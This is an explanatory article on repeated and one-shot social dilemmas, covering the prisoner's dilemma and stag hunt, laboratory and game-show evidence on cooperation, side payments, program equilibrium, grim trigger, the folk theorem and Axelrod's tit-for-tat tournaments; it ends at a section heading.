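# Repeated and One-Shot Social Dilemmas: How Learning, Trust and Verified Agreements Support Cooperation

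## What is a social dilemma, and what changes when it is repeated?

In a social dilemma, each party gains by serving itself whatever the others do, but all of them prefer the result when everyone holds back to the result when nobody does. Common examples are fishing fleets that share a stock, firms that undercut each other's prices and rival states that build weapons. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, holding back for the common benefit is called cooperating, and taking the private gain is called defecting.

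The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve more time than if both had stayed silent. The same entry gives an everyday example. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each can keep a cap or hand it over. Any trade in which one side could take the goods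 and withhold the payment has this form.

### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. A player who cooperates with a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table gives only one player's points because the payoffs are the same for both players.

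| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 40 | S = 12 |
| **Player defects** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

Defecting earns a player 50 points instead of 40 if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore a dominant choice, meaning it does better whatever the other player does. Both players can work this out, so both defect, and each earns 25 points instead of the 40 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

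To see why defecting is the better choice, a player needs to know only the ranking of his or her own payoffs, and nothing about the other player's character, intentions or intelligence. Even if the other player promises to cooperate, a player who fully believes the promise still gains ten points by defecting. Theorists often add a second condition, 2R > T + S (here 80 > 62), so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every time.

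Defection is dominant regardless of the size of the gaps between payoffs, but their size matters a great deal once the game repeats or a player has doubts about a partner. To compare games with different scales, the economists Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Joint defection is then worth 0 and joint cooperation 1. The other two payoffs depend on g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector.

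| Outcome for the player | Points | Minus P (25) | Divided by R − P (15) | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator (T) | 50 | 25 | 1.67 | 1 + g |
| Both cooperate (R) | 40 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect (P) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector (S) | 12 | −13 | −0.87 | −ℓ |

So g is 0.67 and ℓ is 0.87. Cheating a cooperator adds two-thirds of what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting, and a player who is cheated loses a little more than that. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected, g ranges from 0.09 to 2.57, and ℓ goes as high as 8. The conversion assumes that people respond to the proportions and not to the absolute sums. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this by adding the scaling factors to their statistical model, and found that the factors had no significant effect on cooperation.

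A party may defect out of greed when g is large, or out of fear when ℓ is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Philip Pettit's example of disarmament in a world without government. Everyone is better off if all disarm, but a single holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. Because ℓ is very large here, a party may keep its weapons even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

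### Equilibrium, and a game that looks similar

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same moment. They also describe an equilibrium as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, because each party wants to keep it as long as the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint defection passes the test, but joint cooperation fails because each player would switch to defection on hearing that the other will cooperate.

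In the stag hunt joint cooperation passes. The game comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. With the payoffs that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses, one hunter's table is:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

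A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag does best to do the same, and a hunter who expects to be left alone does best to take the hare. Hunting stag together and taking hares separately are both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first, but doubt about the partner can keep them from it. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4p and the hare is worth 3 for certain, so the stag is better only when p is above three-quarters. If the partner is equally likely to do either, the stag is worth 2 and the hare 3, so game theorists call the hare the risk-dominant choice. In the normalised payoffs, g is −1, because deserting a partner who hunts stag lowers a hunter's payoff from 4 to 3, and ℓ is 3.

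A rowing boat can illustrate the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, imagines two men sitting side by side with one oar each, so that a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. This is a stag hunt, because each man will row if he is sure the other will. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each man has his own pair of oars and neither thinks the crossing is worth his own effort, though both would rather row together than stay where they are. Each man then hopes to sit back while the other rows.

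Which remedies can work depends on whether the players are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it is enough to reassure each player that the other will cooperate, whether through a promise, a track record or an inspection. Reassurance achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. Two rival states are in a stag hunt when each would disarm if certain that the other would too, and in a prisoner's dilemma when each would most like to be the only one armed. An outsider watching them build weapons may not be able to tell which game they are in.

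Games in which players choose in sequence need a stricter idea of equilibrium. Suppose the hunters choose one after the other, and the second announces that she will hunt hare whatever the first does. If he believes her, he hunts hare, and then hare is her best choice too. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on a threat she would not carry out, because if he hunted stag, she would earn 4 by joining him and only 3 by hunting hare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. No player would gain by departing from the plan at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. This matters in repeated games because cooperation depends on threats to punish, and a threat is effective only if the punisher would want to carry it out.

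### The hundred-round game

The prisoner's dilemma entered the literature as a repeated game. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession for pennies. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether people would settle on the equilibrium that Nash had just defined. (Nash's thesis adviser, Albert Tucker, saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND and made up the story of the prisoners to explain them to an audience of psychologists.)

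The payoffs favoured Williams. When both cooperated, Alchian earned half a cent and Williams one cent; when both defected, Alchian earned nothing and Williams half a cent. Roth (1993) calculates in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that over a hundred rounds, equilibrium play would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65. *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford student project page, reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. Alchian began by expecting both players to defect. Later he defected from time to time because he resented his smaller share, and Williams usually retaliated on the next move. Both cooperated in every round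 from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash's theory. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to it. Nash disagreed in a comment that Flood printed in full. He wrote that the two players had played "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate games, and that a strategy in such a game is a complete programme that includes reactions to what the other player has done. Nash's objection has held up better than the data, which came from one pair of colleagues playing for pennies and prove little about how people behave. His comment already contains most of the distinctions that later work relies on.

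### Four settings

In a one-shot game the players interact only once, so neither player's choice can affect how the other treats them later. They can base their choices only on the payoffs and any concern they have for each other.

Alchian and Williams, by contrast, played a known number of rounds. Each could respond to the other's move in the next round, except after the final round. Players who reason backwards from that round have reason to defect there, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the hundred-round game, but he thought the chain of reasoning was too long for real people to follow, and he expected cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

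The backward argument starts from a known last round, so it doesn't work when players are uncertain which round will be the last. Nash called this an "indeterminate stop point". Experimenters create it by deciding at random after each round whether to play another, with odds that the players know. A supergame is one whole repeated game against the same partner, however many rounds it lasts.

Players may also change partners. Nash proposed rotating the players and telling them nothing about the others' choices until all the trials were over. That would turn a hundred rounds into something close to a hundred one-shot games, and Nash predicted quite different results. Most modern experiments use a milder form, in which partners stay together for one supergame and then separate, so that people gain experience of the game without building up a history with any one person. Ann could in principle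 still suffer for cheating Bob if Bob took it out on Carol and Carol later met Ann. Some experimenters use a matching scheme that prevents this later meeting. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared it with two simpler schemes and found no difference in how people play the first round. Outside the laboratory, one-shot and repeated games are harder to tell apart. A trader who sees new customers every day is in a repeated game if the customers talk to one another.

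### What δ means

The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can represent either patience or the chance that another round takes place. If it represents patience, a δ of 0.75 means that a point in the next round is worth 0.75 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. One point a round forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 4 points now. If δ is the chance of another round, the second round happens with probability 0.75 and the third with probability of about 0.56, and the expected length of the game is also 1/(1 − δ), or four rounds. Because the sums are identical, one theory covers both.

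When both factors apply, δ is their product. A player who values the next round at 0.9 of this one, and thinks it 80 per cent likely to happen, has a δ of 0.72. A low δ can therefore mean an impatient player or a relationship that may soon end, and these need different remedies. When δ is 0, the game is one-shot. As δ approaches 1, future rounds together outweigh any single round. The term for this influence of expected later rounds is "the shadow of the future".

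Strictly, the two readings match only for risk-neutral people, who value an even chance of two dollars the same as one dollar for certain. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues that paid some players for every round and others only for the last. These schemes create the same incentives only for risk-neutral players, yet behaviour under them was similar. A harder problem is that players may not believe the stated odds, for instance because a server can crash. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore put more trust in comparisons between a higher and a lower δ than in any result that depends on its exact value.

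### What repetition adds

A repeated prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if the players give enough weight to the future. Skyrms takes a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round, and lets each player choose between two plans for the whole repeated game: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Two players with the second plan expect 7.5 points each. A player who always defects expects only 7 against someone with the second plan, so cooperating is better against that partner. Against a player who always defects, defecting is still better, with an expected 5 points rather than 4. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

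When a social dilemma is repeated, players can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. They can also learn what payoffs their choices lead to and how the people they meet tend to play. Trust can grow gradually as each side takes small risks and sees how the other responds. If the players can communicate, they also have time to negotiate an agreement and arrange ways to check whether each side is keeping it.

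## Can people cooperate when the game is played only once?

Many people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting would earn them more money. In experiments, the share who cooperate has ranged from about a quarter to three-quarters.

The cleanest test gives each person a single choice. Heuer and Orland (2019) point out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that people who choose once can't learn from earlier games, react to what others did or build a reputation. Many experiments described as one-shot fall short of this because people play several games, each with a new partner. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, make one choice each, with an anonymous partner in the same room. Two defectors got $2 each. When a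 defector met a cooperator, the defector got $7 and the cooperator got $1. Two cooperators got x dollars each, where x was 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the session. Afterwards the experimenters asked people to guess how many of the others had cooperated, and paid for accurate guesses.

| x | g | ℓ | Cooperated | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 4 | 1 | 23% | 32% |
| $4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 34% | 43% |
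| $5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 51% | 48% |
| $6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% | 58% |

A player who cared only about money would defect in all four versions, but each extra dollar for joint cooperation made a person about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The experiment can't show which feature of the payoffs mattered, because a higher x lowers both g and ℓ. The $3 version is also an unusual dilemma, because a cheater and a victim together receive $8, more than the $6 that two cooperators receive.

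*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants to separate the effects of risk and temptation on cooperation. Mengel measured risk as the share of the joint-defection payoff that a lone cooperator gives up, (P − S)/P, and temptation as the share of a lone defector's payoff that comes from cheating, (T − R)/T. Risk best explained why cooperation differed between one-shot games, while temptation best explained why it differed between games with a known number of rounds. In a post for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that policies to make cooperating less risky are more promising than those to make cheating less tempting.

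That conclusion now looks doubtful for one-shot games. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) reexamined Mengel's 73 games with one-shot play or changing partners. Only 36 were prisoner's dilemmas in which joint cooperation also gave the highest combined payoff, and in those the effect of risk was close to zero. Thirty-six games may be too few to detect a real effect, so Gächter and colleagues also ran an experiment. They assigned each of 1,609 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play one of eight games once. R was always 500 points, while T, P and S varied independently enough to isolate each incentive.

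Between 47 and 64 per cent of people cooperated. Average cooperation stayed at about 55 per cent when the temptation payoff (T) rose from 600 to 800, and making it riskier to cooperate alone had no clear effect either. People cooperated more when joint cooperation offered a larger gain over joint defection. Cooperation was seven or eight percentage points higher when the payoff for joint defection (P) was 200 than when it was 400. Temptation did reduce cooperation in a companion experiment where people played all eight games in a row, perhaps because they noticed the payoffs changing.

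These differences between games are more reliable than the overall levels. Gächter and colleagues labelled the options A and B at random, and most of their participants who played only one game expected their partner to pick the option labelled A. Charness and colleagues always gave that label to cooperation, as did Heuer and Orland. Of Heuer and Orland's 48 students, 75 per cent cooperated, but the temptation to defect was small (85 cents instead of 75) and each student made one choice that applied to ten partners. Rachel Croson's earlier experiment with the same payoffs found 55 per cent cooperation.

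### Larger stakes

Laboratory games rarely involve more than a few dollars, but finalists on the British television show *Golden Balls* played for jackpots that averaged £13,416. Two finalists each chose in secret to "split" or "steal" the jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analysed 574 of these choices and found that 52.8 per cent of finalists split. In the episode with the largest jackpot, £100,150, one finalist split and the other stole.

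When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73.4 per cent of finalists chose to split it. The rate fell to about 45 per cent as the stakes grew. There was no detectable further decline beyond roughly £1,500, even though about a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than the median British annual salary.

The high cooperation rate for small jackpots is puzzling, since £500 was more than the median British worker earned in a week. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that the sum looked like "peanuts" to people who had hoped for tens of thousands. In the early episodes, finalists were more likely to split a given jackpot if it could have been much larger. Doubling the largest possible jackpot raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points. The effect disappeared in later episodes, once contestants could watch the show and learn what sums were normal.

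The show differs from a standard prisoner's dilemma in a way that favours splitting. A player who expects the other to steal gets nothing either way, so ℓ is zero and the player loses no money by looking generous in front of millions of viewers. The producers also chose the contestants, who then spent most of an episode together before the final. We therefore can't infer from the 45 per cent how many strangers would cooperate in private for a year's pay. But it is evidence against the idea that people stop cooperating as soon as real money is involved.

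### Why do people cooperate?

One possible reason is altruism, meaning that players put some value on their partner's money. In the $6 version of the Santa Barbara game, cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the partner $5, whatever the partner does. Anyone who values a partner's dollar at more than 20 cents should cooperate. In the $3 version, cooperating with a cooperator costs $4 and gives the partner $2, so a player would have to value a partner's dollar at least twice as much as their own. Altruism can therefore explain why cooperation rises with x.

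But altruism also predicts that, when x is below 6, players will be more willing to cooperate the more they expect their partner to defect, because helping a defector costs less than helping a cooperator and the defector gains more. Charness and colleagues found the reverse. Among players who guessed that fewer than a tenth of the others had cooperated, 4 per cent had cooperated themselves, while all 12 players who guessed nine-tenths or more had cooperated.

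Reciprocity fits this pattern better. In economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, people will give up money to be kind to someone they believe is being kind to them. If both players feel this strongly enough, joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in its money payoffs becomes a stag hunt once the players' preferences are taken into account. On *Golden Balls*, finalists were about 21 percentage points less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, although only 28 finalists were in that position.

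Charness and colleagues asked for the guesses after people had chosen, so the link between guesses and choices may only reflect players assuming that others were like them. They also asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rate, and the average guess again rose with x, from 46 to 63 per cent. This suggests that people expect more cooperation when it pays more, but it doesn't prove that the expectation causes their own choice. Heuer and Orland asked for guesses before the choice and found almost no correlation between the two among students who had to treat all ten partners alike. In a second group, who could choose how many of the ten to cooperate with, choices followed guesses more closely and the average cooperation rate was lower, at 60 per cent.

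Some people may also cooperate in one-shot games out of habit, because most of their everyday dealings are repeated. Charness and colleagues note that a single index, (R − P)/(T − S), tracks cooperation both in their game and in the repeated games of Dal Bó and Fréchette. This is weak evidence for habit, since the comparison uses only seven sets of payoffs and almost any motive for cooperating would produce a similar pattern.

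Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. At Santa Barbara, people with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, cooperated slightly more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. Misunderstanding may still account for some of the cooperation. When Gächter and colleagues had people play eight games in a row without showing them any results, cooperation generally fell from one game to the next, perhaps because some players thought it over and decided against cooperating. Overall, the evidence favours reciprocity, with altruism and habit adding to it, though nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

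### Paying a partner to cooperate

Players who don't want to rely on each other's goodwill can change the payoffs. The economist Hal Varian proposed a two-stage mechanism for this, which he later tested with James Andreoni. Each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating, then both see the offers and play the game. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) illustrate the mechanism with a dilemma whose payoffs differ between the players. The last column of the table adds an example in which player 1 offers 3 and player 2 offers 4. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

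| Player 1 | Player 2 | No offers | With offers of 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 10, 13 | 11, 12 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 2, 15 | 6, 11 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 13, 2 | 10, 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |

Without offers, player 1 gains 3 by defecting on a cooperator and player 2 gains 2. An offer works if it is larger than the other player's gain from defecting. If player 1 offers 3 and player 2 offers 4, then against a cooperator player 1 earns 11 by cooperating and 10 by defecting, and player 2 earns 12 by cooperating and 11 by defecting, so joint cooperation is now an equilibrium.

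Joint defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets 1 less than by defecting. The offers have turned the dilemma into a stag hunt. Joint defection would stop being an equilibrium if player 1 offered more than 4 and player 2 more than 5, because each would then do best to cooperate whatever the other did. But either player could then offer slightly less, still get cooperation and keep the difference. According to *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, in which Charness, Fréchette and Qin tested the mechanism, every pair of payments that supports cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of their games leaves the players with this kind of coordination problem.

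Experiments by Andreoni and Varian, and later by Charness, Fréchette and Qin, showed that players can sustain joint cooperation in this way. The participants played many rounds with changing partners, so they had time to learn how the offers worked. Two strangers using the mechanism for the first time might do worse. Juergen Bracht tested the mechanism in a simpler game, where the best decision did not depend on guessing the partner's strategy, and also reported encouraging results.

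### Programs that read each other

A player can also make cooperation conditional on what the other player has committed to. Suppose each player submits a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although other researchers had studied the same set-up since the 1980s.

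The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In the earlier dilemma, with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, Ann and Bob each earn 40 if both submit this program. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects, so she earns 25 at most. The same is true for Bob, so neither player can gain by switching, and the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so Ann and Bob still need some reason to expect the cooperative program from each other.

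The rule is fragile because one extra space in Ann's copy makes both programs defect. A more robust program cooperates outright with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise simulates the other player's program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated copy cooperates outright. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. A player who submitted a program that always defects would earn 50 a tenth of the time and 25 otherwise, or 27.5 on average, against 40 for cooperating. These programs respond to a defection within the same move, whereas a partner in a repeated game has to wait for the next round.

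Payments and programs both require safeguards that a bare one-shot game lacks. Offers of payment need an enforcer, such as a court or an experimenter who holds the money. Without one, a player has no reason to pay once the game is over. The partner can foresee this and will treat the offer as worthless, which restores the original dilemma. Programs need no court, but each player must be able to read the code that will actually make the other's choice, and neither may replace their code afterwards. If Ann could show Bob the cooperative program and secretly run another, she would defect and take the 50.

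### Talk

Conversation can raise cooperation even though it provides no enforcer and no commitment that the other player can read. Cashman, Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt (2023) tested this in *Small Talk as a Contracting Device* with a one-shot game between an investor and an operator. If the investor stays out, each gets $3.50. If the investor puts money in, an honest operator earns $5 and the investor earns $5 on average, while a dishonest operator takes $9 and leaves the investor nothing. A purely selfish operator would take the $9, so a selfish investor who expected this would stay out.

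Some pairs had a three-minute video call before they learned the rules, so they could not make promises about their moves. Among people who had no contact, 41 per cent of investors put money in and 41 per cent of operators were honest, so both would have happened in 17 per cent of random pairings. After a call, the figures rose to 53 per cent of investors and 56 per cent of operators, and both happened in 31 per cent of pairs. The increase among investors could be chance, but the increase among operators is less likely to be. The calls did not help investors spot honest partners. Of the operators whose investors trusted them, 58 per cent were honest, compared with 53 per cent of the others, a difference too small to be meaningful. The calls probably had an effect because people treat someone better after meeting them.

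About half the finalists on *Golden Balls* explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so than finalists who made no such promise. Their opponents were no more likely to split after hearing a promise. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, a review by David Sally, cited by van den Assem and colleagues, found more cooperation when the other player had made a promise, even a non-binding one. Television contestants may have discounted promises because anyone planning to steal also had a reason to make one.

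The wording of a promise, and whether it was volunteered, also help predict cooperation. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) studied a similar game show. Contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to share, as van den Assem and colleagues report, but a promise prompted by the host did not predict sharing. *Malleable Lies*, another study of statements before high-stakes play on television, links conditional or merely implied promises to less cooperation. It suggests that people who plan to defect dislike lying outright and prefer words they can later defend as true. A spoken "I will if you will" is therefore a poor sign of cooperation, although it is close to what a cooperative program commits its owner to.

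In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk can lead to cooperation without an enforcer, but only among people who care about keeping their word or about the person they have met, because it doesn't change the payoffs for anyone else. In a stag hunt, players need only reassurance that the other will cooperate. Cashman and colleagues had pairs play a stag hunt twice, without telling them that the second task would repeat the first. Of 55 pairs that did not talk between games, 10 hunted stag together in the first game and 11 in the second. Pairs that had a three-minute call between games were two and a half times as likely to hunt stag together in the second game as pairs that did not talk.

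## When does repetition make cooperation rational?

Repetition makes cooperation rational when the future cooperation that a player would lose by defecting is worth at least as much as the gain from defecting. How much the future must matter depends on the payoffs and on how the other player punishes defection. The easiest punishment to analyse is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for ever.

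Suppose Bob plays grim trigger and Ann is deciding what to do. In the normalised payoffs, always cooperating earns her 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects now, she earns 1 + g in this round. Bob then defects in every later round, and the best she can do is to defect as well, for 0 a round. Her total is therefore 1 + g, and cooperating is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

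Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

Ann can't do better by cooperating for a while and cheating later, because she faces the same choice with the same payoffs after any run of cooperative rounds. Bob's threat also satisfies subgame perfection, because defecting is his best choice once he expects Ann to defect for ever. This requires Ann to keep defecting after she has cheated, so in the version of the strategy in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, both players defect for ever once either has defected.

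In points, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) designed experiments around this condition, keeping T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and setting R at 32, 40 or 48. The last two columns of the table compare Ann's expected points from always cooperating with those from defecting, when Bob plays grim trigger.

| R | g | Lowest δ for cooperation | Cooperate or defect, δ = 0.5 | Cooperate or defect, δ = 0.75 |
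|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 0.72 | 64 or 75 | 128 or 125 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 80 or 75 | 160 or 125 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 96 or 75 | 192 or 125 |

When R is 48, an 8 per cent chance of another round is enough to make cooperation rational, because a player who cheats gains only 2 points and loses 23 in each later round. When R is 32, a player who cheats gains 18 points and loses 7 in each later round, so the players need to expect about three and a half rounds together.

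The condition doesn't include the sucker's payoff, S, because a player who is sure that the partner is using grim trigger never expects to be cheated. S matters a great deal if the player has doubts, and a stricter test called risk dominance includes it.

### The folk theorem

The same kind of threat can sustain many arrangements besides steady cooperation. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough and there is no known last round, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than they would get under punishment.

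James Friedman published a precise version in 1971. If some pattern of play gives every player a higher average payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game does, then a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game yields exactly those average payoffs whenever δ is above some threshold below 1. The proof uses a generalised grim trigger, in which everyone follows the pattern until someone departs from it, and then they all play the one-shot equilibrium for ever.

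Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to harsher punishments. They used a player's minimax payoff as the benchmark, which is the most the player can secure when the others try to keep that payoff as low as possible. Their extension makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst Bob can do to Ann is defect, and she then gets P, the same as in the one-shot equilibrium. In other games the minimax payoff can be lower. For example, a firm can eliminate its rival's profit by flooding the market, even though both would make a profit in the one-shot equilibrium.

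Flooding the market also hurts the firm that does it, so the firm needs a reason to carry out the threat. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player strategy, both sides punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern. If either side stops punishing early, the punishment starts over. Both go through with it because that is the quickest way back to cooperation.

With three or more players, those who punish an offender may need a later reward that the offender doesn't share. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where no such reward is possible. Three players each choose between two options, and each receives 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they also receive 0, and any later reward for them would go to the offender too. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player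 an average payoff of at least a quarter, however patient the players are.

The folk theorem only establishes what is possible. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium at any δ, since nobody gains by cooperating with a player who always defects. Unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. For example, when R is 40, Bob could defect in every second round while Ann always cooperated. Ann would average 26 points and Bob 45. If both were patient enough, Ann would accept this because she would otherwise average 25.

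This makes the theory hard to test. According to Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, subgame perfection puts almost no limit on what an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions. The theory's firmest prediction is for cases where δ is too low to support cooperation. When R is 32 and δ is 0.5, for instance, defection is the only equilibrium for players who care only about their points.

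### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Many strategies can support cooperation, so the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out which ones do well in practice. Around 1980 he invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the program with the highest average score won.

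The first tournament had 14 entries. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 63 strategies. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, and tit-for-tat won again.

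Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to five properties. It was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it went back to cooperating as soon as the other player did, it was not designed to outscore its opponent, and it was simple enough for others to understand. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It won with the highest average score because it reached joint cooperation with many different partners.

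Tit-for-tat's mildness is a weakness because a player can cheat and then win back its cooperation by cooperating once. Suppose R is 32 and δ is 0.75, where grim trigger just deters cheating. Against tit-for-tat, Ann could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 50 and 12 points in turn, for a total worth about 135 points, compared with 128 for steady cooperation. Each time she defects, she gains T − R in that round and loses R − S in the next, so tit-for-tat deters alternation only when δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.9 here. In Axelrod's game, this threshold is two-thirds. In his second tournament, each match had only a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, so δ was far above the threshold. We can therefore learn little from his results about short relationships.

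Later critics asked how much tit-for-tat's success depended on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code for the 63 strategies and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's strategy, which had come third in the original tournament, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might well have announced a different winner with different random draws.

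The field also suited tit-for-tat. Many entrants in the second tournament knew that it had won the first and designed their programs to cooperate with it, and on average the strategies cooperated 75 per cent of the time. Tit-for-tat was hard to beat as long as these programs made up most of the field. When Knight and colleagues added one outside strategy at a time to the field, tit-for-tat came first in 85 per cent of cases. But in a tournament of 272 strategies, it did not make the top 16. Most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by machine learning, and they cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker opponents.

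Axelrod's programs also never made mistakes. If two players use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they take turns defecting until another accident stops them. With R at 40, they average 31 points a round instead of 40. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten of the original 63. Borufsen's strategy, which resembles tit-for-tat but has ways to break out of alternating retaliation, came tenth. This comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have built in more forgiveness if Axelrod had told them to expect errors.

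The tournaments are good evidence that strategies which reciprocate and forgive do well among similar strategies. They don't show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general, and no strategy could be, because the best reply depends on what the other players do.

### Would players carry out a punishment that hurts both?

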